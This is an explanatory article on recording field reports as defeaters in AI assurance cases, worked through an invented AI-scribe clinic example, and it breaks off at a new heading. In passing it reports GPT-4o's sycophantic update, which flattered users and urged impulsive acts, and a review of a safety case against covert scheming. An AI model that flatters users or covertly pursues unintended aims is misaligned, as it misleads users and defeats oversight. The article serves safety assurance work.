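# Recording user reports and field observations in AI assurance cases as defeaters and residual doubts

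## What is an assurance case, and what is a field report?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Safety cases have a long history in aerospace, rail and nuclear engineering, and developers and hospitals now write them for AI systems too. The evidence usually comes from planned work such as tests, analyses and design reviews. Once a system is in use, people also comment on it: a patient complains, a nurse mentions a habit, or a visitor notices something odd. These accounts can give good reason to doubt the argument, but they are descriptions without scores, and a case built around test results has no obvious place for them.

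### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence, or smaller claims, to the larger claim.

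In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) sees the explicit argument for why the evidence is enough as the chief novelty of an assurance case. Standards for critical software have long specified what developers must produce. The guidelines for commercial aircraft software, for instance, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs but give no explicit rationale for them.

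Claims usually stack. In 2013 Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, worked through a small case about a medical device whose settings users type in on a keypad. In outline it runs:

- Claim: entry errors caused by the keypad's design are mitigated.
  - Subclaim: the chance of pushing several keys at once is acceptably low.
  - Subclaim: the keypad markings are unambiguous.
    - Evidence: a design review that found no ambiguities.
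    - Evidence: logs that show no user errors.
  - Subclaim: the chance of key "bounce", where one push enters two values, is acceptably low.

The argument consists of the steps that connect each claim to the subclaims or evidence below it. Accepting the three subclaims justifies accepting the top claim only if no other faults matter in a keypad. Similarly, the logs justify "unambiguous" only if an ambiguity would have shown up in them. Engineers often draw such trees as diagrams, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation, but an indented list has the same content.

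Each step in an assurance case can give strong support at best, not proof. Rushby explains that for proof, the people who build the case would have to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, and they have finite resources for doing so.

### Who writes a case, who reviews it, and what hangs on it

The English health service offers a concrete picture. Two mandatory standards govern clinical risk in health software, and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains how they divide the work. Under the first, DCB0129, the manufacturer assesses the risks of its product. Under the second, DCB0160, the hospital or practice that adopts the product assesses them again for its own setting. Each must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer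 oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the product might harm a patient and the controls against each, and a clinical safety case, which argues from that work that the system is safe for release. (NHS England has since asked manufacturers and users how to improve both standards, in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.)

The organisation that wants to sell or use the system also writes the argument that it is safe. Rushby names confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a view already held, as the main human weakness to guard against when judging a case. Outside readers are one remedy. Lee and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers write the case, regulators check it before approval, and audit bodies follow it across later versions of the system.

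An outside reader needs to know what an assurance case is for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as exploratory research. They recommend that reviewers ask for an explicit statement of the decision a case supports. That decision also affects how much a doubt about the case matters, since a doubt that hardly matters in a research exercise may be decisive when a hospital is about to start using the product.

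### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may be wrong. The idea comes from the philosophy of defeasible reasoning, which studies good arguments that new information can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example from Roderick Chisholm, in which the fact that something looks red is a reason to think it is red, until one learns that all the light around it is red. John Pollock developed the idea into a theory of two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting. Goodenough and colleagues add a third kind, undermining.

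A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, typically with a counterexample. If users of the medical device enter wrong values because they misread a key, the claim "the keypad markings are unambiguous" is false, even if the design review found no ambiguity.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Suppose the experts reviewed a keypad and found nothing ambiguous, but the device now has a later design. Their review then establishes nothing about the current product.

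An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is accurate. The logs may correctly show no errors, but if only a handful of people have tried the keypad, perhaps nobody has yet met a situation in which the markings mislead. This doubt removes a reason to think the markings are unambiguous, without giving any reason to think they are ambiguous.

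A defeater can be worth recording even if it turns out to be false. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small drone whose case requires that "the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight". The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". An analyst can write that down before anyone has seen a faulty monitor, and then check the monitor. Gohar and colleagues also observe that the search for defeaters relies heavily on the judgement and creativity of safety analysts, who are prone to confirmation bias. That is a reason to listen to people who see the system at work and had no part in writing the case.

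### Four sorts of field report

A field report is any qualitative account of what somebody saw or experienced while the system was in use. Lee and colleagues count operational and field data as one of seven families of evidence. That family includes field reports as well as measurements such as error counts and response times. It helps to separate complaints, incident reports, outside observations and testers' remarks, because the people who make them can see different things. The strengths and limits below are inferred from how each kind of report comes about, not from experiments.

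A complaint comes from someone the system has affected. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who consented to AI transcription and later found, in a medical letter, a statement about using a drug she had never taken. Her complaint shows that an error got past every check between the consultation and the letter, and she knows the facts of her own life better than any auditor. One complaint cannot show how often such errors happen. Patients also have little way to tell whether the software or the doctor introduced an error, and they can complain only about records they get to read.

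Staff file incident reports, usually through an official channel and soon after the event. NHS England expects organisations to keep a safety incident log throughout a product's life and to raise important incidents with the manufacturer and with a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. A good incident report gives a time, a sequence of events and an outcome, so that an investigator can trace it back to the record. Incident reports can't be used to work out how often incidents happen, because staff report only what they notice and find time to write up. Even when a project asks users for their opinions, they may comment on only a small share of cases. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to help create 7,545 notes over two months in 2024, and they evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They had a survey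 form built for the purpose, so ordinary incident reporting probably covers a smaller share.

Outside observations come from people who neither operate the system nor depend on it, such as auditors, researchers and inspectors. They can spot habits that users no longer notice or would rather not report about themselves. But an observer sits in on few sessions, and people may behave better in front of a stranger. A national body can look more widely, but in less local detail. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports such findings by Healthwatch England, a body that speaks for patients, and says that twenty-seven AI scribes are in use. A clinic that uses one of them has a reason to check its own notes, though it does not yet know whether its own product makes these mistakes.

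A tester's remark is a comment from someone who is trying the system out and watching for failure. It often describes something the test plan didn't cover, such as "it muddles the doses when two people talk at once". The tester knows what the speakers actually said, and someone else can usually recreate the conditions, so the remark is good evidence that the failure can happen. But the tester hasn't seen whether it happens in ordinary consultations, or whether a hurried clinician would spot it.

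An absence of reports needs to be interpreted as carefully as any of these. In the keypad case, the clean logs count as evidence only if the device recorded errors accurately, enough people used it, and both the users and the conditions were typical. Goodenough and colleagues left the last two doubts open in their worked example. Much the same doubts apply when a clinic has received no complaints.

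### An invented example: the clinic's draft notes

In this invented example, a clinic uses an AI system that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A clinician reads each draft, corrects it and signs it. The clinic's safety case claims that the system is acceptably safe to use there, which depends heavily on the subclaim that *clinicians catch clinically significant errors before signing*.

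Two pieces of evidence support that subclaim. In an accuracy test, assessors compared drafts with recordings from what the case describes as a representative sample of the clinic's consultations and found few significant errors. In a simulated review study, researchers planted errors in drafts, and the clinicians who reviewed them found nearly all the errors. The argument is that few errors reach the clinicians and that clinicians find the ones that do.

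Real clinics rely on the same claim. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action, and it lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks. The narrative review *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, but it also warns that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

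After some months the clinic has three field reports:

- **Report A.** A nurse says that clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings.
- **Report B.** Three patients find a discontinued drug listed as current.
- **Report C.** An observer sees the system confuse the speakers when an interpreter is present.

If clinicians signed the three notes in Report B, and if the drug could do harm or mislead the next prescriber, then nobody caught three clinically significant errors. This counts against the claim itself, so B is a rebutting defeater. Whether the software misheard the patient or copied an old medication list matters for the repair but hardly for the claim, which is about what clinicians catch. One confirmed case is enough to make the claim false if it means that clinicians catch every significant error, but if it means that they catch nearly all of them, three cases out of an unknown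 number of notes are little evidence either way, so the clinic has to say which it meant.

Report A is an undercutting defeater because it casts doubt on the step from the simulated study to the claim. The nurse mentions no missed errors, and the study may have been flawless, but the clinicians in it read the drafts because that was their task. If their colleagues don't read the drafts on a busy evening, how well clinicians find errors while reading shows little about which errors get caught in practice.

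Report C bears on the accuracy test, which the clinic says used a representative sample. If the sample contained no consultations with an interpreter, that description is wrong. If it contained some but the assessors never checked who had said what, the error count is too low. Either way, C is an undermining defeater. This label depends on how the clinic wrote up its evidence. If the clinic had stated only that drafts from a certain set of recordings were accurate, that statement could still be true, and C would undercut the inference from those recordings to the clinic's actual patients. The gap is plausible, since NHS England warns that these products may perform unevenly where participants speak English as a second language.

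All three reports could turn out to be mistaken or trivial. The nurse may have watched one colleague on one bad evening, the patients may have been reading old printouts, and the observer may have sat in on only one consultation. But each report identifies a specific part of the argument that it would weaken if it held up. If the clinic's safety officer put the reports in a complaints folder, a reviewer of the safety case would never see them. The officer could instead enter each one in the case itself, beside the claim, evidence or step it challenges, but would then need to decide how to write the challenge down.

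## What is lost when field reports become scores?

The clinic's safety officer could record the three challenges as numbers, such as a satisfaction rating, a count of complaints or the share of notes that clinicians sign within a few seconds. Numbers are easy to put beside test results, and a manager can track them from month to month. In 2025 OpenAI had both numbers and testers' remarks about the same product, and the company went with the numbers when the two conflicted.

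### When testers and metrics disagree

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of tasks, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and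 some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concern. It had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it launched because the users in the trial seemed happy, which it now calls the wrong decision.

User ratings had probably also helped to cause the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, because users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a score based on those ratings will rise as the model flatters them more. The ratings also don't record users' reasons. A written comment such as "it agrees with everything I say" would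 have given OpenAI something to investigate.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to blocking a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment before release.

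This is one company's account of one failure, written with hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this episode how far to trust such remarks. But it does show how easily people discount a vague remark when they weigh it against a good score. In an assurance case, the testers' unease could have been recorded as an undercutting defeater of the inference from "users like the model" to "the model behaves as intended". More good ratings would not have resolved the doubt, because it was about what good ratings prove.

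In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. The first sent requests for one model to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of them at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The average rate also hid how unevenly the bug affected users, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

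The complaints weren't enough by themselves either. The early ones looked like normal variation in user feedback, and later ones contradicted each other because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

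Much the same happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the tool worse. At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, engineers investigated with a broader set of evaluations, and one of these showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the faults.

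### Safety performance indicators

Neither company describes these checks as part of an assurance case. The safety performance indicator is the main quantitative tool for a case that must stay valid while a system is in use. It comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of an indicator as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold "to condition a claim" in the safety case.

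*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric compared with a threshold to condition a claim. The metric is a measured value, such as incidents per million kilometres. The threshold turns that value into a yes or no. Whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1% of the objects it should detect depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives. "To condition a claim" means that the answer bears on a particular claim in the safety case. How smoothly a taxi company's cars take corners is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on the result.

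As long as the metric stays on the right side of the threshold, the indicator supports its claim. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody yet knows why. For Koopman and Kane, a breach means that the people who wrote the case overlooked something or assumed something untrue, and should correct the argument.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can fail while its indicator stays within bounds, because the metric detects only some of the ways the claim can be false. Large safety cases also contain more claims than anyone can monitor. Ratiu and colleagues therefore write out the argument that a company implicitly makes when it relies on indicators, which is that it has chosen enough of them to cover the important claims, collects and analyses breaches in time, and responds effectively, for instance by lowering a vehicle's speed or grounding the fleet.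 They list eleven ways this argument could fail and propose monitors for them, including one that looks for accidents that no lower-level indicator warned of. They call this initial work and have yet to validate the monitors.

A breach doesn't have to count as all or nothing. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. They do the same for each indicator. If an indicator held in *r* observations and failed in *s*, then

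- *b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Ten observations without a breach give a belief of 0.83 and leave 0.17 uncertain. If two of the ten are breaches, belief is only 0.67 and disbelief is 0.17. A second rule combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim and immediately moves some belief to disbelief after any breach. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues contrast this with qualitative defeaters, which in their view can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged.

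In a test of the method on a simulated car that detects traffic cones, belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed too many cones, then slowly recovered as clean observations came in. The formula gives the same result whether or not anyone has found out why the detector failed. This hardly matters for a brief glitch, but if the cause is still there and can produce failures again under the right conditions, the recovery is misleading.

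### The nurse's remark as a number

Report A in the clinic example was a nurse's remark that clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings. Suppose the clinic turns this remark into an indicator. The metric is the share of each week's AI-drafted notes that clinicians sign within ten seconds of opening them, and the threshold is 5%.

The clinic now needs a claim to attach the indicator to, which already changes the report. The nurse's remark undercut the step of reasoning from a simulated study, in which clinicians found planted errors, to the claim that clinicians catch errors in practice. An indicator can't attach to a step, so the clinic must first write down what the step assumed, that *clinicians read drafts before signing them in ordinary work*. This helps because a reviewer can now see the assumption and question it. But a reader who sees only the new claim and its indicator may not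 realize that the simulated study is weak evidence unless the claim is true.

The indicator's ten-second limit is too short to catch every note signed without a proper reading. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the software produced 248 notes with a median of 168 words. The study estimates that reading them all would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds a note. At that speed a clinician reads about 40 words in ten seconds, so anyone who signs a typical note that fast hasn't read it properly on that screen. A clinician who signs after fifteen seconds hasn't either, but the indicator counts that note as fine. Correcting a draft takes much longer than reading it. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each one.

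The number is useful because it covers every note, including those from evenings when the nurse is at home, and the clinic can take it straight from the software's log. It doesn't depend on who is willing to speak up about a colleague. It can also show whether the nurse saw a widespread habit or one person's lapse on a single night.

Turning the nurse's report into a weekly score first loses the link to busy evenings. In a hypothetical week with 1,000 notes, 100 are from busy evenings. Clinicians sign 40 of those 100 within ten seconds, and 9 of the other 900. The weekly share is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, which is just within the threshold, but the share on busy evenings is 40%. The clinic could calculate a separate figure for evenings, but it would know to do so only because the nurse had mentioned them.

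A score also omits the reason. The word "busy" in a report points to staffing or appointment times as the thing to fix, while a percentage could equally reflect a confusing screen or too much trust in the software. The log cannot show that a clinician had already read the draft on another device. If managers set the percentage as a target, clinicians can meet it by leaving a note open while they do something else.

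A different metric would have different gaps. The clinic might count the notes that clinicians sign without changing a word. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot with 31 physicians, this was true of 143 (14.9%) of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, and physicians may have signed others without reading them. The share of words changed is also hard to interpret because the physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

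Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, object that aggregate scores of this sort don't show what a clinician changed. They read and classified 713 edits from 200 notes. Medication accounted for 27.3% of the edits, and 7.2% swapped everyday words for medical terms or the reverse. In one medication example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg". This edit alters two words, as a change of style might, but a patient's dose depends on it.

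### Computing confidence in a whole argument

An indicator reduces one doubt to a number. Some researchers want to reduce the whole case to a number by scoring each piece of evidence and calculating how much confidence the top claim deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link statements by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish ignorance from disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

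Most proposals rested on a single worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway managed to reproduce ten of these examples, then altered the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They kept as close as they could to the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. For nine of the twelve proposals, they found a case in which the result was implausible.

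The commonest fault, in six techniques, was that good evidence masked bad. One example concerned a system with 21 hazards. Its technique rates how far the evidence is sufficient for the claim that the developers have dealt with all identified hazards, how far it is insufficient, and how much remains uncertain:

| Version of the example | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
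| Evidence for one hazard almost worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Reasonable evidence, plus a bad operating history | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Evidence for one hazard almost worthless, 19 other hazards counted as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second version, assessors have almost no trust in the evidence that the developers removed one of the hazards, yet the total hardly changes. In the third, the system has performed badly in actual use, and the total again hardly changes. The technique rates both arguments as acceptable. A field report entered as one low score among twenty good ones would have just as little effect. Graydon and Holloway note that accepted safety practice is to investigate any unwelcome result before deciding to overlook it, and they fear that a reassuring total would give people an excuse to skip the investigation.

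The last row shows a different fault, which they found in three techniques. The system and the evidence are the same as in the second row, but the analyst has grouped 19 hazards under one heading, and this grouping alone changes the argument from acceptable to unacceptable.

Another technique calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that its developers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut that 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Someone with almost no confidence that all the hazards had been identified could not credibly be 86% confident that the system was safe.

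They also looked at the evidence that the techniques work and found only one experiment, with 31 master's students. The students' judgements differed from the calculated results by about as much as from their own earlier judgements. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set up and test the technique.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They did not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong, and their counterexamples can't show how often a technique would give misleading results in ordinary use. A method that gives odd results in extreme cases may still beat unaided judgement on average, but showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies, and Graydon and Holloway put that burden on those who propose the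 method.

Newer methods have dealt with some of this. For example, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply an immediate penalty for a breach, so that a long clean record does not simply offset it. Other problems remain. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some of their formulas assume independent pieces of evidence, though in practice several metrics often come from the same dataset or model. They also describe practical adoption as weak, and say practitioners are mainly concerned about the extra effort. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) repeats Graydon and Holloway's warning for the most advanced AI models, but notes that Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probability method in their Assurance 2.0 approach to avoid the problem.

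### What numbers do better

These objections are to calculating one figure for a whole argument, not to measuring one thing well. Some dangers are almost impossible to notice without measurement.

In practical drift, people relax safeguards a little at a time, nothing goes wrong, and the risk gradually rises. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate this with invented figures for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along the runway. A safeguard that disengages the camera system when it goes wrong worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. To get more aircraft through, the operators let the plane stray further before the safeguard acts. Judged by the original requirement, the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 runs. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises by about half, though the official risk category stays the same.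 After the operators relax the emergency braking too, the chance is about fifteen times the original, but there has been no accident, and an observer on any one day might well have noticed nothing.

The calculation works only because the metric kept its original definition. If the operators had redefined "failure" to match their looser rule, the record would no longer have shown the deterioration. The clinic would also have to keep its ten-second limit while it watches for a trend, even if someone later suggests a better limit.

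Thresholds help because people can set them before they know the results. A clinic that has set a threshold of 5% in advance will find it harder to explain away a result of 7%. For a newly updated AI system, Lee and colleagues suggest a safety case in which the indicators stay within bounds the developer declared beforehand, and the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks.

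If the clinic compares two versions of its software, it should compare the same clinicians on similar shifts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments spent 22 seconds less editing each AI-assisted note than each ordinary one. But there was no significant difference among the 164 clinicians who wrote both kinds.

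Numbers also help prevent people from giving a vivid story too much weight. Suppose a safety case allows for one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, and one happens. Koopman and Kane point out that this may be the incident the case allowed for, or part of a trend that exceeds the allowed rate, and that only records from the whole fleet can show which. The nurse's remark raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Counting matters for the reports themselves too, since Anthropic investigated in 2025 because complaints persisted and became more frequent.

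### When to use both

An indicator alone is enough when the claim is about a quantity the clinic can measure completely, as with "the software produces a draft within a minute". A defeater alone makes sense when the event is too rare for a rate to mean much, which may be true of Report C, about the system confusing speakers when an interpreter is present. If the clinic sees two patients with interpreters a month, a percentage will be uninformative for a long time, but someone can listen to the recordings this week.

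The clinic should use a defeater and an indicator together when a report describes a cause that is likely to recur and leaves a measurable trace, but the measurement can't capture the whole doubt. Report A meets these conditions. The officer would record the nurse's remark, including the mention of busy evenings, as a defeater against the step from the simulated study. The officer would also attach the ten-second indicator to the claim that clinicians read drafts before signing, with a separate figure for evenings. A breach would show that the habit is common enough to act on, and investigators could use the defeater to decide where to look. If the indicator stays within bounds, the defeater remains open until someone has also checked whether clinicians who take longer than ten seconds find the errors.

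No experiment has tested this division of labour between written doubts and indicators on field reports, though research on self-driving cars connects them in a similar way. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, start from the uncertainties in an assurance case, use defeaters to challenge its claims, and derive the indicators from those challenges, so the written doubts determine what to measure.

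A serious report can also arrive while every indicator is within bounds. The officer then has reason to record a second defeater, against the indicators themselves. If the three patients in report B are right that their notes list a drug they no longer take, and clinicians spent a full minute on each of those notes, then the errors got through in a way that the clinic can't detect by measuring how long clinicians take to sign.

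## How does eliminative argumentation record a field report?

The clinic's safety officer needs a way to write the three reports into the safety case. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and eliminating them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, at first calling it "eliminative induction". Because the argument consists of doubts and answers to them, the officer can add a nurse's remark alongside the engineers' own doubts.

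### Eliminative induction

People usually become confident in a system because it keeps working. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. According to *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023), the investigation found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years.

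Francis Bacon objected to this kind of reasoning in 1620. In his view, a general statement gains support by holding in many different circumstances, any of which could have shown it to be false. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, the biologist Karl von Frisch tested whether they would return to sugar on a piece of blue card. Repeating that trial could never rule out that the bees were following a smell or a shape, so von Frisch had to vary those too.

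Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, apply the same idea to engineering. They write the general form of an argument as:

if *E* then (usually) *C*, unless *R*, *S*, *T*, …

*E* is the evidence, *C* is the claim, and *R*, *S* and *T* are defeaters. The dots stand for exceptions nobody has thought of yet. On this view, a successful test matters only if it eliminates a defeater. If 15,000 tests without a failure are enough to eliminate a doubt about reliability, 30,000 are no better.

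Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe eliminative argumentation as a contrary approach because it argues negatively, by refuting the reasons a claim could be false. How much confidence an eliminated doubt adds is a separate question.

### The parts of the argument

Goodenough and colleagues draw the argument as a "confidence map". It contains claims, evidence and defeaters, and it also spells out the inference rules that most assurance cases leave unstated. In the keypad example, one rule is that if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous. Each kind of defeater attaches to a different part of the map:

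| Defeater | Attaches to | Example from the keypad case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | *Unless* users made errors because they misread the markings |
| Undermining | Evidence | *But* the experts reviewed an old design |
| Undercutting | An inference rule | *Unless* the people who tried the keypad were atypical |

By convention, a doubt about a claim or rule begins with "unless" and a doubt about evidence begins with "but", which makes the map easier to read.

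In such a map, evidence makes a claim more credible only by eliminating a defeater. Doubts about the evidence and the inference rule then go beneath them. The original method did not allow subclaims to support a claim, but Diemert and colleagues allow it because it is useful in practice.

An author could in principle keep adding doubts forever, so Goodenough and colleagues let the author stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. According to Graydon, a later version of the method has two marks for the end of a branch. "OK" on a rule means the rule is true by definition, so nothing can undercut it. "Assumed OK" means only that the author thinks another doubt would be unproductive, and a reviewer may disagree.

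### The clinic's reports as "unless" statements

Before any field report arrives, the clinic's map might look like this:

- Claim: clinicians catch clinically significant errors before signing.
  - *Unless* clinicians overlook significant errors when they review drafts.
    - Evidence: in a simulated study, clinicians found nearly all the planted errors.
      - *But* the researchers scored the results wrongly. (Eliminated: a second researcher rescored them.)
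    - Rule: if clinicians find nearly all the errors in a study, they find nearly all of them at work.
      - *Unless* the clinicians in the study are more careful than their colleagues. (Open.)
      - *Unless* real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. (Open.)
  - *Unless* drafts contain so many significant errors that some are bound to get through.
    - Evidence: an accuracy test found few significant errors in a representative sample of consultations.
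      - *But* the assessors tested an earlier version of the software. (Eliminated: the version numbers match.)
    - Rule: if the sampled drafts contain few significant errors, so do the clinic's drafts in general.
      - *Unless* the sample was too small. (Eliminated: a statistician checked its size.)

To add a report, the officer turns it into a statement that is either true or false, then finds the part of the map that would be in doubt if the statement were true.

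Report A, the nurse's remark about busy evenings, undercuts the rule that leads from the simulated study to ordinary work. The officer writes under that rule: *Unless clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings.*

The officer puts Report B, from the three patients, directly under the claim. Three bad notes would not refute a claim that clinicians catch nearly all errors, so the officer writes: *Unless clinicians regularly sign notes that list a discontinued drug as current.* The patients' experience is a reason to take this doubt seriously but doesn't prove it.

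Report C concerns the sample in the accuracy test. The officer checks the list of recordings and finds none with an interpreter. Under that evidence goes: *But the sample left out consultations with an interpreter, in which the system confuses the speakers.*

In each case the defeater describes what may be wrong, and the report is evidence for it. Diemert and colleagues also treat reports from field trials as counter-evidence that makes a defeater more credible. The officer should keep the original wording of each report beneath its defeater, with the date and source. If a second nurse describes the same habit, the officer can add that remark to the existing defeater instead of writing a new one.

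### Eliminate, narrow or leave open

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to evidence against a claim. People can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the counter-evidence is mistaken, or accept it and have less confidence in the claim. The clinic uses three of these.

To eliminate the doubt from Report B, the officer looks up the three patients' signed notes and finds that all of them list the drug as stopped. The patients had been reading old printouts. This explains the report, but the defeater could still be true of other patients, so a pharmacist compares 200 signed notes with the pharmacy's records and finds no discontinued drug listed as current. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result is therefore enough to eliminate a doubt about something clinicians do regularly,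 but not about an occasional slip. Before closing the branch, the officer also needs to check the new evidence for doubts, such as *But the pharmacy's records are out of date*.

The clinic answers Report C by narrowing its claim to "in consultations without an interpreter, clinicians catch clinically significant errors before signing". The accuracy test no longer has to cover consultations with interpreters, and the defeater no longer applies. Goodenough and colleagues discuss a similar case, a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. If its makers can't fix it, they can claim only that it works reliably above freezing, and tell users not to run it below that.

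Narrowing the claim means the clinic has to stop using the system when an interpreter is present, so patients who need one lose whatever benefit the system brings. It also raises a new doubt: *Unless clinicians switch it on anyway.* Any larger claim that relied on the old wording needs the same restriction.

Report A stays as a residual doubt. Goodenough and colleagues use that term for every defeater that nobody has eliminated. Diemert and colleagues mark a defeater as "residual" only when the assurance case's authors consider it acceptable without further argument, and the clinic follows this stricter use. The officer records why the clinic accepts the doubt for now: few notes come from busy evenings, the test found few significant errors in drafts, and managers are shortening the evening lists. None of these reasons shows that the nurse was wrong, and a reviewer can object if they seem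 too weak to justify accepting the doubt.

Nobody has eliminated or decided to accept the two doubts that were already open, which concern unusually careful clinicians and errors that are hard to spot.

### Counting the doubts

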